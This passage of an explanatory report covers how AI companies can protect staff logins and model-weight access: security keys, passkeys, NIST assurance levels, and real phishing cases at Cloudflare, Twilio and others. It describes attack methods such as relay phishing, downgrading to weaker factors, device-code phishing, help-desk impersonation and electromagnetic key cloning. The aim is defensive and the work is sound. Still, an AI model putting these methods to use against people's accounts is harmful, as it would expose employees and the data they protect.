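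But the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the attacker can phone the employee, claim to be from IT support and read it out. In a relay attack, the fake page can display the number from the genuine one, and the employee copies it into the app. Number matching proves that the employee has received the number for this login, but not that the login comes from the employee's own browser. It is still a worthwhile improvement, because the attacker has to deceive the employee instead of just sending prompts until the employee approves one, but a company should not treat it as phishing-resistant.

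### RAND's minimum

SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels, requires MFA on all devices and accounts with sensitive access. RAND says the factors are usually a password and either a text message or an authenticator app, so any of the methods described here would meet the requirement.

RAND also warns that "slightly more advanced" social engineering (deception aimed at staff) can defeat the most common forms of MFA. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, but a text code no longer reliably does so. RAND observes that even amateurs can run automated phishing at enormous scale, and they can rent the $400-a-month service that overcomes MFA.

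RAND requires hardware security keys or equivalent logins at SL2 only for "sensitive interactions", meaning access to the weights, to code that can reach them, and to code or settings that affect the system's security. A company could follow that rule and still let staff open their email, chat and design documents with a password and a text-message code.

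## Hardware security keys and passkeys

An employee can type a password, or a code from a text message or app, into the wrong website. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a USB port or taps against a phone, gives the employee no code to type. It signs login requests with private cryptographic keys stored on the device, and each signature works only for the site where the employee registered the key.

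Security keys follow FIDO2, a set of open standards. One of these, WebAuthn, covers the exchange between a website and the browser, and a companion standard covers the exchange between the browser and the key. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the current version of WebAuthn in August as *Web Authentication* (2026). A FIDO2 login credential is commonly called a passkey. It can be stored on a security key, in the security chip of a laptop or phone, or in a password manager.

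### Registration and login

An employee registers a security key once with each site, or once with the company's single sign-on. The server sends the browser a random challenge, and the employee touches the security key. The device generates a new pair of cryptographic keys for that site alone, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the server to store. The public key can check signatures but can't make them. Copying the server's database therefore doesn't let a thief log in, unlike copying the secrets that a server keeps for authenticator apps.

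One security key can work with any number of sites because it doesn't need to store their private keys. *Security Keys* (Lang, Czeskis et al., 2016), a paper by Google engineers on U2F, the forerunner of FIDO2, describes how this works. The device encrypts each private key with a secret that no other device has, and the server stores the result. At the next login, the server sends the encrypted key back and the device decrypts it. Newer security keys can also store credentials in their own memory, so the employee doesn't need to type a username.

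A login takes six steps:

1. The server sends the browser a new random challenge and the site's identity, which is normally its domain name.
2. The browser checks that the page on screen is entitled to use that identity. It then writes down the challenge and the page's web origin (the start of its address, such as https://login.example.com). This record is the client data.
3. The browser sends the site's identity and a hash of the client data to the key.
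4. The key looks for a credential registered for exactly that site. If it has none, it returns an error.
5. The employee touches the key and, if the server requires it, enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint.
6. The key signs, and the browser sends the signature to the server for checking.

The signed content has two parts, joined end to end (‖):

authenticator data = SHA-256(site identity) ‖ flags ‖ counter

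signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 32-byte output. The flags take up one byte and record, among other things, whether the employee touched the key. The counter takes up four bytes. At an ordinary login the key signs two hashes, the flags and the counter, or 32 + 32 + 1 + 4 = 69 bytes.

The server checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the origin and the site's identity are its own, that the flags meet its rules, and that the signature matches the stored public key. Lang and colleagues timed three security keys, which took between 0.19 and 0.66 seconds to sign.

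### Why a relayed login fails

In July 2022, attackers put a fake login page at cloudflare-okta.com to trick employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that uses Okta as its identity provider. Okta's customers usually log in at an address like company.okta.com, so this example assumes that the genuine page was at cloudflare.okta.com and that staff had registered their security keys there. When an employee types a password into the fake page, the attacker's software forwards it to the genuine page, receives a challenge, and passes the challenge to the fake page for the employee's key to sign.

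The fake page must specify which site the signature is for. If it specifies cloudflare.okta.com, the browser rejects the request because a page at cloudflare-okta.com can't use that domain. If it specifies its own domain, the browser passes the request to the key, which returns an error because it has no credential for that domain. Sending the key the employee's genuine credential also fails, because the key compares the site where the credential was registered with the site making the request, and the two differ by one character.

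Even if a faulty key signed anyway, the client data would contain the origin https://cloudflare-okta.com and the authenticator data would contain the hash of the wrong site. The genuine server would reject both. The attacker can't correct them, because any change to the signed content invalidates the signature.

This property, called origin binding, makes a login phishing-resistant. An employee using a password manager can override its address check by pasting the password manually, but with a security key there is nothing to paste.

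The company decides how narrow origin binding is. If a server registers keys for a whole domain, such as example.com, a page on any subdomain can ask for a signature, including a forgotten marketing site that an attacker has taken over. The server therefore has to check the origin against an exact list of its login pages. The 2026 version of WebAuthn also lets a passkey work across several domains with the same owner, at least five according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. The genuine site publishes the list of domains, so a phisher would have to alter that site to add their own domain.

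### Touch, PIN and attestation

FIDO2 distinguishes user presence from user verification. User presence means that someone touched the key, which stops a remote attacker from collecting signatures while the key sits unattended in a laptop. However, a thief could also touch the key. User verification means that the key has also checked a PIN or a fingerprint. The key does this check itself and sends the server only the result, so the PIN doesn't travel over the internet and is useless to anyone who doesn't have the key.

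With user verification, a security key provides two factors and can replace the password. WebAuthn's default setting for user verification is "preferred". Under that setting, W3C's checking procedure ignores the verification flag, so a touch alone is enough. A company that drops passwords therefore needs to change the setting to "required" to prevent a thief from opening an account with only a stolen key.

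The server must also check what kind of device made the signature, since software on an ordinary laptop can imitate a security key and set any flags. Attestation makes this check possible. At registration, the device signs its new public key with a second key that the manufacturer installed, and it supplies a certificate showing the make and model. A company can then accept only models it trusts.

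If every device had its own attestation key, websites could use it to track people. Lang and colleagues therefore recommended giving the same attestation key to a whole batch of devices, which still lets a server reject a batch with a known flaw. Employers have less need for this privacy, and W3C allows an enterprise form of attestation that includes the device's serial number, so a company can accept only the keys it issued. This is worth doing at an AI company, because an intruder who reaches the registration page could otherwise add a key bought in a shop.

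### Synced passkeys and NIST's levels

Passkeys are either device-bound, meaning they can't leave the device that created them, or synced, meaning a cloud account, such as the one behind an employee's phone, copies them to the employee's other devices. Both kinds use the same signatures and defeat relay attacks. But anyone who takes over the cloud account may be able to copy a synced passkey to a device of their own.

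NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, part of the agency's 2025 guidelines, lists risks of syncing passkeys through the cloud. An attacker may break into the cloud service or get through its account recovery process. Some services also let people share passkeys with other users, who can then misuse them. NIST's remedies include encrypting the keys with a secret that the cloud provider doesn't know, and using device management to prevent sharing and restrict recovery.

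The worst case for an employer is a work passkey stored in an employee's personal cloud account, because the company can't set that account's recovery rules or see who gets into it. The engineer in the LastPass breach had created a similar problem by linking a personal vault to a business one.

Two flags in the authenticator data show the server whether a passkey can be synced and whether it has been. A company can use these flags to refuse any passkey that can be synced, but it also needs attestation, because an untrustworthy device could set them incorrectly.

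NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* ranks logins by how much confidence they give that the right person is logging in. The levels are AAL1 ("basic confidence"), AAL2 ("high") and AAL3 ("very high").

| Login method | Phishing-resistant? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Security key, touch only | Yes | AAL1 |
| Password and text-message or app code | No | AAL2 |
| Synced passkey with PIN or fingerprint | Yes | AAL2 |
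| Password and touch of a security key | Yes | AAL3 |
| Security key with its own PIN or fingerprint | Yes | AAL3 |

The levels don't track resistance to phishing very well. A synced passkey and a password with an app code both qualify as AAL2, although a relay attack defeats the code but not the passkey. NIST partly compensates by requiring AAL2 systems to offer at least one phishing-resistant option and requiring US federal agencies to make their staff and contractors use one.

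AAL3 requires a private key that nobody can export, held in protected hardware, so it excludes synced passkeys. A passkey in a laptop's security chip can qualify if the chip meets the same conditions. AAL3 also requires a new login at least every 12 hours and recommends one after 15 minutes of inactivity.

Staff with access to model weights, or to the code and settings that protect them, should have device-bound passkeys that meet AAL3. RAND's SL2 rule on sensitive interactions covers roughly the same people. The rule also accepts an equivalent to a hardware key, but if a company counted synced passkeys as equivalent, access to the weights would depend partly on a cloud account's recovery process. For staff without such access, a synced passkey in a company-managed account is a reasonable choice, and much better than a code.

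W3C's example for employers combines a USB key with the fingerprint sensor built into a computer. The employer mails a key that already holds a device-bound passkey and sends a temporary PIN separately, so someone who intercepts the package can't use the key.

### Google's roll-out

Lang and colleagues' account of how Google gave security keys to more than 50,000 employees is still the fullest published description of a staff roll-out. Before the change, most staff used one-time codes, typically from a USB device that typed the code for them. In a comparison of two days of logins, employees with security keys logged in markedly faster than those using codes, and none of their attempts failed, compared with 3% of attempts with codes.

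Part of the gain came from giving most employees a tiny key that stayed in the USB port, so they only had to touch it. Google issued one key per computer, or about two per employee. Each key cost about as much as the device it replaced, so Google spent more on hardware overall, but its support staff estimated that the switch saved them thousands of hours a year. Requests for help rose slightly as the roll-out expanded and then fell. Throughout, employees who used codes needed more help than those who used keys.

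These figures show that keys are practical in a large technology company, but they don't show that keys prevent account takeovers. Lang and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit of better security is attacks that don't succeed, which are hard to count. They were also evaluating their own design, and two days is a short time.

Evidence on takeovers came two years later, when Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since it began requiring keys in early 2017. That is about 127,000 employee-years without a case. The usual rule of thumb for zero events would put the true rate below about one in 40,000 employees a year.

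The calculation assumes that Google noticed every takeover, but Google's spokesperson claimed only that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers". Google also didn't say how many employees attackers had phished in earlier years, so there is no earlier figure to compare with zero. It controls its employees' computers, its login servers and the browser most of them use, which makes a roll-out easier than at most companies. Still, Google is a constant target, and 18 months without a known takeover would be surprising if keys gave little protection.

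### Twilio and Cloudflare

The attack on Cloudflare was part of a wider campaign that also targeted Twilio, a company that sends text messages and makes phone calls for businesses. The two cases are unusually comparable because the same attackers used the same trick on both within a few weeks.

In mid-July 2022, current and former Twilio employees received hundreds of text messages that seemed to come from their IT department. The messages said that a password had expired or a schedule had changed, and linked to fake Okta login pages at addresses such as twilio-okta.com. Some employees entered their credentials. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes how the attackers then got into internal administrative tools and viewed customer data. Twilio became aware of the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the attackers active on 9 August. As the investigation went on, Twilio raised its count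 of affected customers from about 125 to 209, out of more than 270,000.

The attackers also accessed the accounts of 93 users of Authy, an authenticator app that Twilio owns, and registered extra devices to those accounts. An attacker can use an extra device to generate the victim's login codes for other services. Phishing a few employees at one supplier therefore also exposed the second factors of people outside the company.

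At Cloudflare, at least 76 employees received messages within a minute on 20 July. The attackers had registered the fake domain less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's automatic monitoring to catch it. Cloudflare (2022) confirmed that three employees entered their passwords, and KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that credentials intercepted from the attackers also showed at least three victims. The fake page forwarded passwords to the attackers at once and then asked for a one-time code. Cloudflare required a security key for every application instead of a code, and the attackers couldn't get past that requirement.

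Cloudflare responded about as fast as anyone could expect. Employees began reporting the messages within a minute or so, and two minutes later the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake domain. The team spent roughly the next half hour finding and suspending compromised accounts, and it reset the leaked passwords 47 minutes after the first reports. But an attacker can relay a code in a few seconds. Without the keys, the response would probably have come too late to keep the attackers out, though it might have limited what they could do.

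The comparison between Cloudflare and Twilio is limited because the companies differed in more than their second factors, and each wrote the account of its own incident. Cloudflare also used its post to advertise its security products. But its main claim doesn't depend on the comparison, because its login records show attempts with correct passwords that failed at the security key check. Twilio gave FIDO2 keys to all its employees after the breach, which is consistent with that claim.

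### Deployments at AI companies

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI began requiring individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives vetted security researchers access to more capable models, to use passkeys stored on physical security keys. Synced passkeys don't qualify, and NIST also disallows them at AAL3. Members who don't comply get only the default models. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2, reports that the rule is meant to make compromised accounts harder to obtain and resell.

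The program covers outside users, but the FIDO Alliance adds that OpenAI already protects its own staff and infrastructure with YubiKeys, the most widespread brand of security key. That doesn't establish whether every employee must use one, or whether employees can log in another way. The alliance also has an interest in promoting the technology, and OpenAI recently became a member. Even so, it would be odd for a company to require physical keys for customers but let engineers with access to the model weights log in with text-message codes.

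### Cloned keys

A security key is secure only if nobody can get the private key out of it. In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that private keys could be extracted from the YubiKey 5 Series. The time these devices' chip took for one step of the signing calculation varied slightly depending on secret values. By holding a probe near the chip and recording its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, Roche could work out the private key for an account and make a working copy.

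The flaw was in software by Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. According to NinjaLab, Roche's company, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security evaluations at the highest level. It affects every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7, released in May 2024. Owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so a company can only get rid of the flaw by replacing the devices. Attestation certificates can include a firmware version, which may help a company find the affected keys.

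For most people the risk is small. The attacker needs the key itself, expensive equipment, technical skill and, according to Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware*, detailed knowledge of the account. NinjaLab advises that using an affected key is still safer than using none. The skill required isn't very rare, though. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security firm NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks, partly with equipment it made in its own lab.

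An intelligence service could clone a security key if, for example, a researcher left it in a hotel room. Stealing the key would be simpler, but the researcher would notice and report the theft, whereas a key can be put back after it is cloned. The attacker would still need the password or PIN if the login requires one.

The counter in the authenticator data gives some chance of detecting a clone. It goes up with every signature, and the server stores the latest value. Suppose the counter stands at 500 when the attacker copies the key. The attacker logs in with the clone and the server records 501. When the employee next logs in, the genuine key also sends 501, and the server detects that the number hasn't gone up. This warning comes only after the attacker has logged in, and W3C leaves the response to each server's operator. Some devices don't have a counter and always send zero.

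### Malware, lost keys and services without support

Malware on the employee's computer is a more common problem than cloning. The key relies on the browser to identify the site requesting a signature, so malware that controls the computer can request a signature for the genuine site and wait for the employee to touch the key. Most keys have no screen, so the employee can't see what the touch will approve and may mistake the request for an ordinary login.

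The phishing page that targeted Cloudflare employees had a second stage of this kind. After collecting a code, it would have downloaded a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. No employee got that far, and Cloudflare believes its security software would have blocked the installation.

Malware can also avoid the key by waiting until the employee has logged in, then using the open session or copying its token. As a partial defence, Lang and colleagues suggested requiring a touch of the key before important actions as well as at login. An AI company could require a touch each time someone requests access to model weights. An attacker with only a stolen token couldn't supply it, and malware on the employee's own machine would need the employee to touch the key at the right moment.

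Employees also lose keys. Someone who finds a key can do little with it if the login also needs a password or PIN, but the owner can't log in without it. The usual solution is to register two keys and keep the spare somewhere safe. Otherwise, the employee depends on the company's recovery process, which attackers may be able to abuse. The company must also cancel the lost key. NIST says there is no central list for revoking passkeys because each site uses a separate passkey, and it recommends single sign-on partly to reduce the number of places where they must be removed.

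Some services still don't accept security keys. In 2018, KrebsOnSecurity could name only a handful of major sites that did. Support is much wider now, and the FIDO Alliance counts three billion passkeys in use, but a company may rely on an old internal tool or a small supplier that accepts only passwords. The company can often put such a service behind a login that requires a key, as Cloudflare did with its older applications. Otherwise, the account depends on a random password and any second factor the service offers.

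### Post-quantum keys

A signature proves identity only as long as nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. W3C's sample code for registration offers three signature algorithms, two based on elliptic curves and one on RSA, and a large enough quantum computer could break all three.

Quantum computers are a less urgent threat to logins than to encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them in ten years, but a recorded login signature is useless once its challenge expires. To forge logins, the attacker would need a quantum computer that could break the old keys while the company still accepted them.

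WebAuthn should be fairly easy to adapt to post-quantum signatures, because the server lists the algorithms it accepts each time someone registers a key. Security keys are harder to adapt because their chips are small and slow, and ML-DSA, the main signature scheme in the post-quantum standards that NIST completed in 2024, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with about 70 for an elliptic-curve signature. Google released experimental firmware in 2023 that combined an elliptic-curve signature with an early version of ML-DSA, so the approach can work. But a company whose keys can't take new firmware will have to buy new ones and register every employee again.

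Switching early to the wrong scheme would also be a mistake. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using one of its models found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says the full attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. No production system was affected. Signing with both an old and a new algorithm, as Google's firmware did, protects against an unexpected weakness in one of them, since an attacker has to break both.

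Before ordering several thousand keys, a company should ask the manufacturer when it will support post-quantum signatures and whether keys bought now can be upgraded.

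## Account recovery, fallback logins and stolen sessions

An account protected by a security key is only as secure as the easiest way to get into it without the key. The login page may accept a text-message code instead, the help desk may replace a key that a caller claims to have lost, and an attacker who steals the session token issued after login can use it without the key.

Attacking the passkey itself is rarely the easiest way into an account. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (2026) tested two such attacks. In one, the victim uses a corrupted device that generates keys the attacker already knows. In the other, the attacker changes which certificates the victim's browser trusts, so a fake server can pass for the genuine site. Both took substantial effort and resources, and the paper concludes that passkeys largely resist phishing, as claimed.

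### Weaker methods left switched on

Websites keep other login methods available because people lose and break their security keys. Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues (2021), in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?*, showed how a phisher can exploit this. The phisher relays the victim's password to the genuine site, which asks for the security key. The fake page asks for the key too. The victim touches it, but the phisher can't use the result and ignores it. The phisher then chooses another method on the genuine site, such as an authenticator code, and the fake page asks the victim for that code. The victim may mistake this third request for extra security.

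The researchers tried this on 51 people with an imitation of Google's login page. It fooled 55% of them, and another 35% might have been susceptible in practice. The other 10% spotted the phishing email or the wrong address before they reached the request for the key, so we can learn little from them about whether people notice the switch. The researchers also found that 23 of the 100 most popular websites supported security keys. All 23 let users log in with a weaker method, and most made users register that method first.

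That survey is five years old, but the practice continues. According to OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)*, the login page for an ordinary OpenAI account offers the most secure method first but lets the user pick any other method they have turned on. Anyone who has the user's password can therefore choose among the same methods.

Attackers use this outside the laboratory. *Threat actors* (Winterford, 2025) describes a campaign in which someone posing as a company's chief executive sent employees Slack messages asking them to log in without FastPass, Okta's phishing-resistant login app. Other attackers have tried to persuade privileged users to unplug their security keys, or have shown them pages suggesting that the key was defective. Winterford works for Okta and recommends its product, but the request is good evidence that the attackers' phishing page could not get past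 FastPass, since they would otherwise have had no reason to make it.

These tricks fail if the account has no weaker login method, or if the company's login rules refuse it. Giving every employee a security key is therefore not enough. An administrator also has to set each application to require a phishing-resistant login, and preferably delete old phone numbers and authenticator apps from each account.

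The page where people add login methods needs the same protection. *A Security and Usability Analysis of Local Attacks Against FIDO2* (2023) found five services that let someone add a new security key with only a password, even when the account already had a key. A thief with the password could register their own key. Requiring a touch of an existing key before adding another would fix this.

### Device-code phishing

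Device-code login is for machines that can't easily show a login page, such as a television or a remote server with no screen. The machine requests a short code from the identity provider and displays it with a web address. The user opens that address on a laptop or phone, enters the code and logs in. The identity provider then sends a token to the machine that requested the code.

In device-code phishing, the attacker requests a login code for their own machine and sends it to an employee with a plausible reason to enter it. Taiwo and Dubree (2026), in *The New Hotness in Phishing*, point out that the victim completes a real login on Microsoft's own page and approves real MFA prompts. A security key doesn't prevent this, because the employee is on the genuine site and the key signs as it should. The token then goes to the attacker's computer.

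Criminals have taken up the method quickly. In March 2026, Microsoft and law enforcement disrupted Tycoon2FA, the relay-phishing service. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* reports that new servers appeared within a day or two and that attackers began to show interest in device codes. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) reports that by September the device-code service EvilTokens had become one of the leading phishing services, and that Microsoft and its partners disrupted it too. Resetting the victim's password isn't enough to remove these attackers, because administrators also have to find and delete the devices the attackers have registered (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing Campaign Hits 305 Organizations*).

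Some phishing uses AI companies' names as bait. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* describes websites for fake events, including an OpenAI livestream and an Anthropic presentation at an Amazon conference. Visitors who chose to log in with Microsoft were given a device code to enter, while those who chose Google saw a relayed copy of Google's login page.

Microsoft advises blocking device-code login except where the business needs it. An AI company may well need it, because its engineers work on remote machines all day. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI in the Post-Password Era*, notes that the command-line version of OpenAI's coding tool offers device-code login for such machines, and that it works with passkeys and hardware keys. The company can still limit device-code login to the people and tools that need it, and most staff would never notice the restriction.

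### The calls about passkeys

In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign, active since May, that used the move to passkeys as a pretext. The attacker calls an employee's personal phone, claims to be from the IT help desk, and says the employee must update a passkey or other login setting immediately. The attacker often texts a link to a site with the employer's name in its address.

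Attackers often used the passkey story as a pretext to lead employees through a relay attack or a device-code login during the call. In the relay attack that Microsoft described minute by minute, the employee had used an MFA method that wasn't phishing-resistant. Two minutes after the first login attempt, the attacker was listing the applications that the account could open, and by the eleventh minute was requesting access to shared documents and email.

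The attackers then added their own MFA method, such as a new phone number or authenticator app. In one log from 4 September, the new method appears about three minutes after the employee's authenticator was last used. In another case, attackers logged in with a stolen password and an authenticator app they had probably registered days earlier.

*Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a related scheme that Okta has followed since April. An operator controls the fake pages in real time while someone talks to the victim on the phone. The pages prompt the victim for the password and then for whatever the genuine site requires next. If the site uses number matching, the fake page shows the victim the number to enter in their app.

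After that, the pages imitate passkey registration and ask the victim to save a list of words as a "recovery key". The words do nothing, but Okta thinks they keep the victim busy while the attacker registers a passkey in the victim's real account. Microsoft then emails the victim that a new passkey has been added, as the victim expects. Okta reconstructed this from the phishing software and hadn't directly observed a compromised Microsoft account, so the last step is an inference, though a convincing one.

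Attackers in both campaigns got people to approve a login by a weaker method, or to approve a token for the attacker's device, without breaking a passkey. In Okta's version, the attacker ends up with a working passkey for the victim's account. The passkey pretext probably succeeds partly because few employees know what real registration looks like. Real registration normally brings up a prompt from the device or browser, and it never involves reading out a code.

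A company can make these calls much less useful by restricting changes to login methods. Microsoft recommends requiring a new phishing-resistant login from a managed device before a method can be added, and Okta recommends notifying the user of every change. Notification is weaker because the caller can explain it away. A new employee has no key to log in with and so can't register one under Microsoft's rule. The company has to hand over the first key in person or send one that it has already registered.

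### How a help desk gives an account away

Attackers can also phone the help desk and pose as an employee. In a typical reset, the caller says they have lost their phone or key, and the agent asks some questions to confirm who they are. The agent then removes the old login methods and issues a temporary password or code, which the caller uses to register a new method. If the caller is an impostor, the company has given them a valid login, however strong the old key was.

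Help desk agents have a hard time verifying a caller's identity. A genuine caller has lost what would normally prove who they are, so the agent falls back on facts such as a date of birth, a staff number or a manager's name. Criminals can buy or look up many of these, and Microsoft thinks the attackers in the passkey campaign studied their targets on professional networking sites. The agent has probably never met the caller, and employers usually judge help desks on how quickly they get people back to work.

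Attackers can also keep trying. If agents refuse 99% of impostors' calls, an attacker who calls 50 times still has about a 40% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the calls are independent. Agents should therefore record refused requests where their colleagues will see them.

Impersonation appears to have led to large losses at two companies. In September 2023, hackers reportedly got into the casino operator MGM Resorts by phoning its help desk and posing as an employee. MGM put the damage at about $100 million. In April 2025, attackers got into the British retailer Marks and Spencer. Its chairman told Parliament that they used a sophisticated impersonation that also involved a third party. The company expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million. Public accounts of both cases are less clear about which check failed.

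A sound procedure keeps most lost keys away from the help desk and makes the remaining resets slow and visible:

1. The company gives each employee two keys and registers both. Someone who loses one logs in with the other and cancels the missing key.
2. An employee who has lost both goes to an office with photo identification. If they work remotely, their manager confirms who they are on a video call, which the agent sets up using contact details from the staff directory.
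3. The agent ends all the account's open sessions, removes the old login methods and notifies the employee, the manager and the security team.
4. For the next day or two, the account opens only low-risk services. Access to model weights returns only after a second person approves it.

The agent shouldn't accept a chat message as the manager's confirmation. Microsoft found that in a few cases attackers used one compromised employee's Teams account to send the passkey story to colleagues, and they could also use a compromised account to confirm a reset. Video is better, but convincing fakes are getting easier to make, so a visit is worth requiring for staff with access to the weights.

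*Is FIDO2 Passwordless Authentication a Hype or for Real?* (2022) argues that relying on extra keys for recovery is neither practical nor cost-effective. This is a fair point about the general public, who would have to buy a second key and keep track of it, but it is less persuasive for an employer. Google gave its staff about two keys each and, by its own estimate, still saved support time.

Delays in account recovery are the hardest part to justify inside a company, because two days of a researcher's lost work is expensive. But the delays cost little if the employee can still read email and join meetings, and few people will lose both security keys in a given year.

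### What a stolen session allows

On many services, a thief who copies an employee's session token can continue the session from another computer and see whatever the employee would see, even if the employee logged in with a hardware key on the genuine site.

Infostealer malware collects the tokens that browsers and other programs store, and sends them to the attacker along with any saved passwords. It may need to run only once. *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* (Sultan, 2026) reports that the security company ANY.RUN analysed 1,258 suspicious submissions in which fake downloads and setup guides for ChatGPT and Claude stole company credentials and browser session data. Command-line programs also store tokens. Vaughan describes how OpenAI's coding tool, after the user has tapped a passkey, stores its token either in the operating system's credential store or in an ordinary file in the user's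 home folder.

Changing the password may leave a stolen session open. For a compromised account, Microsoft says to end the active sessions, cancel the refresh tokens (longer-lasting tokens that a program exchanges for new session tokens), reset the credentials, and remove any login methods and mailbox rules that the attacker added. On OpenAI accounts, logging out of all devices can take up to 30 minutes. In Microsoft's timeline, the attacker had been requesting documents for nearly 20 minutes by that point.

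Shorter sessions limit the damage from a stolen token. A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its life left, which is 15 days for a 30-day session and 6 hours for a 12-hour one. The attackers Microsoft observed took fewer than 1,000 files or emails an hour, probably to avoid attention. At that pace, a thief could take up to 360,000 items in 15 days but only 6,000 in 6 hours. Even so, 6,000 well-chosen documents could include most of what a competitor wants to know about a research project. A relay attacker also gets the token at login, and so has the full 12 hours.

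Asking for another touch of the key before sensitive actions, as Lang and colleagues suggested, works better because a stolen token alone is then not enough. The company has to decide how often to ask. If every service required a new login every 60 seconds, people would have to log in up to 480 times in an eight-hour day and would soon touch their keys without thinking. An interval this short makes more sense for access to model weights, security settings and the page for adding login methods, because few people spend long there.

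A third approach is to tie the session to the device. In a device-bound session, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys at login, keeps the private key in the computer's security chip and gives the server the public one. The server issues a token that lasts only a few minutes, and the browser has to sign a new challenge to renew it. A thief who copies the token can use it until it expires but can't renew it, because the private key stays in the chip. Google has developed such a scheme for Chrome. Okta's FastPass similarly checks the device when someone presents a stolen token from another device, and Winterford says it can be set up to log the user out everywhere.

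Device binding has two gaps. Malware that stays on the employee's computer can still use the session. In a relay attack, the attacker's computer completes the login, so the server ties the session to that computer. Device-code phishing has the same effect. Device-bound sessions therefore supplement phishing-resistant logins but can't replace them. Companies can close part of the second gap by accepting logins only from managed devices, which Microsoft recommends for email, shared documents and other sensitive applications.

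### OpenAI's Advanced Account Security

OpenAI has published a design that addresses account recovery, fallback logins and stolen sessions, though for its users rather than its staff. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (30 April 2026) announced an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts that also covers OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The setting is meant for people at higher risk of attack, such as journalists, dissidents and researchers.

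| | Ordinary account | With Advanced Account Security |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Password and any MFA method the user has turned on | Passkeys or security keys only |
| Codes by email or text | Available | Disabled |
| Recovery | OpenAI's support staff check the user's identity over several days and allow one login by email | Spare passkeys and keys, or a single-use recovery key followed by a 48-hour wait |
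| Sessions | Standard length | Shorter, with an email alert for each login |

The user has to register at least two passkeys or security keys, one of which must work across devices, and save the recovery keys. OpenAI then logs the user out everywhere, which ends any session a thief already had.

OpenAI's support staff can't reset the password, turn off Advanced Account Security or add a login method for an account that uses it, so attackers can't talk them into doing so. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) links this restriction to how often attackers deceive support workers.

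A phisher could still ask a user for a recovery key, and the 48-hour wait helps only if the user learns of the attempt in time. Users can also turn the setting off, which brings back passwords and email recovery. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, they "may be asked" to log in securely first. If OpenAI doesn't always ask, a thief with a stolen session could restore the weaker methods.

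The setting is compulsory for vetted security researchers in Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak. OpenAI first planned to require it from 1 June without a physical key, but individual members now need one. Yubico (2026), which makes YubiKeys, gives 1 September as the start date for the key requirement, though OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October to comply. OpenAI checks the key's model by attestation when the member registers it.

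The member's second login method can still be a synced passkey. OpenAI's eligibility rules depend on which keys a member has registered. If logging in with the synced passkey also opens the restricted models, an attacker could target the cloud account that holds it instead of the hardware key. Requiring two physical keys would prevent that attack but cause more lockouts.

The rule also leaves out organisations, which go through a separate process. In April, OpenAI said organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on uses phishing-resistant logins. Since individuals can apply only for the lower of Daybreak's two tiers, access to the most permissive models depends mostly on how well these organisations protect their logins.

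None of this shows how OpenAI's employees log in. Advanced Account Security isn't available for company-managed accounts, although OpenAI expects to extend the work to businesses.

The main objection is that a user who loses every login method and the recovery keys may lose the account for good. OpenAI can't meet its users in person, so any recovery it offered would rely on evidence that an impostor might fake. But an employer can check its staff's identities face to face, so it could copy the ban on resets by phone without locking anyone out permanently.

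Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* raises a problem with automation. Programs couldn't run unattended if every request to a model required someone to touch a hardware key, but a thief can steal whatever the programs use instead. OpenAI has accepted the risk of theft by letting programs reach its models with API keys, which are long strings of characters that work without a person present. For GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model, it also requires requests to come from approved network addresses, so a stolen API key shouldn't work from the thief's own network.

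Forrester adds that companies have to pay to ship and replace hardware keys, that people with limited dexterity or vision may find them hard to use, and that they may be unavailable in some countries. It suggests software passkeys with secure syncing as a more convenient alternative. That is reasonable for most users, but syncing would again let attackers get in through the cloud account.

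## Access that does not pass through the staff login

Programs use credentials of their own, such as API keys. An employee or administrator sets up the credential once, and after that nobody has to log in. An attacker who gets hold of the credential, or of the software that stores it, can often reach company data without being asked for a password or security key.

### How a program gets an employee's access

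Suppose an engineer wants Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to work on code in GitHub, a service where developers store and review software. The engineer clicks a button in Codex that opens GitHub in the browser, then logs in, with a security key if the company requires one. GitHub lists the permissions Codex requests, such as reading code or proposing changes. If the engineer agrees, GitHub issues Codex a token. Codex sends the token with every later request, and GitHub checks it without requiring another login. Most links between online services work this way, through a standard called OAuth.

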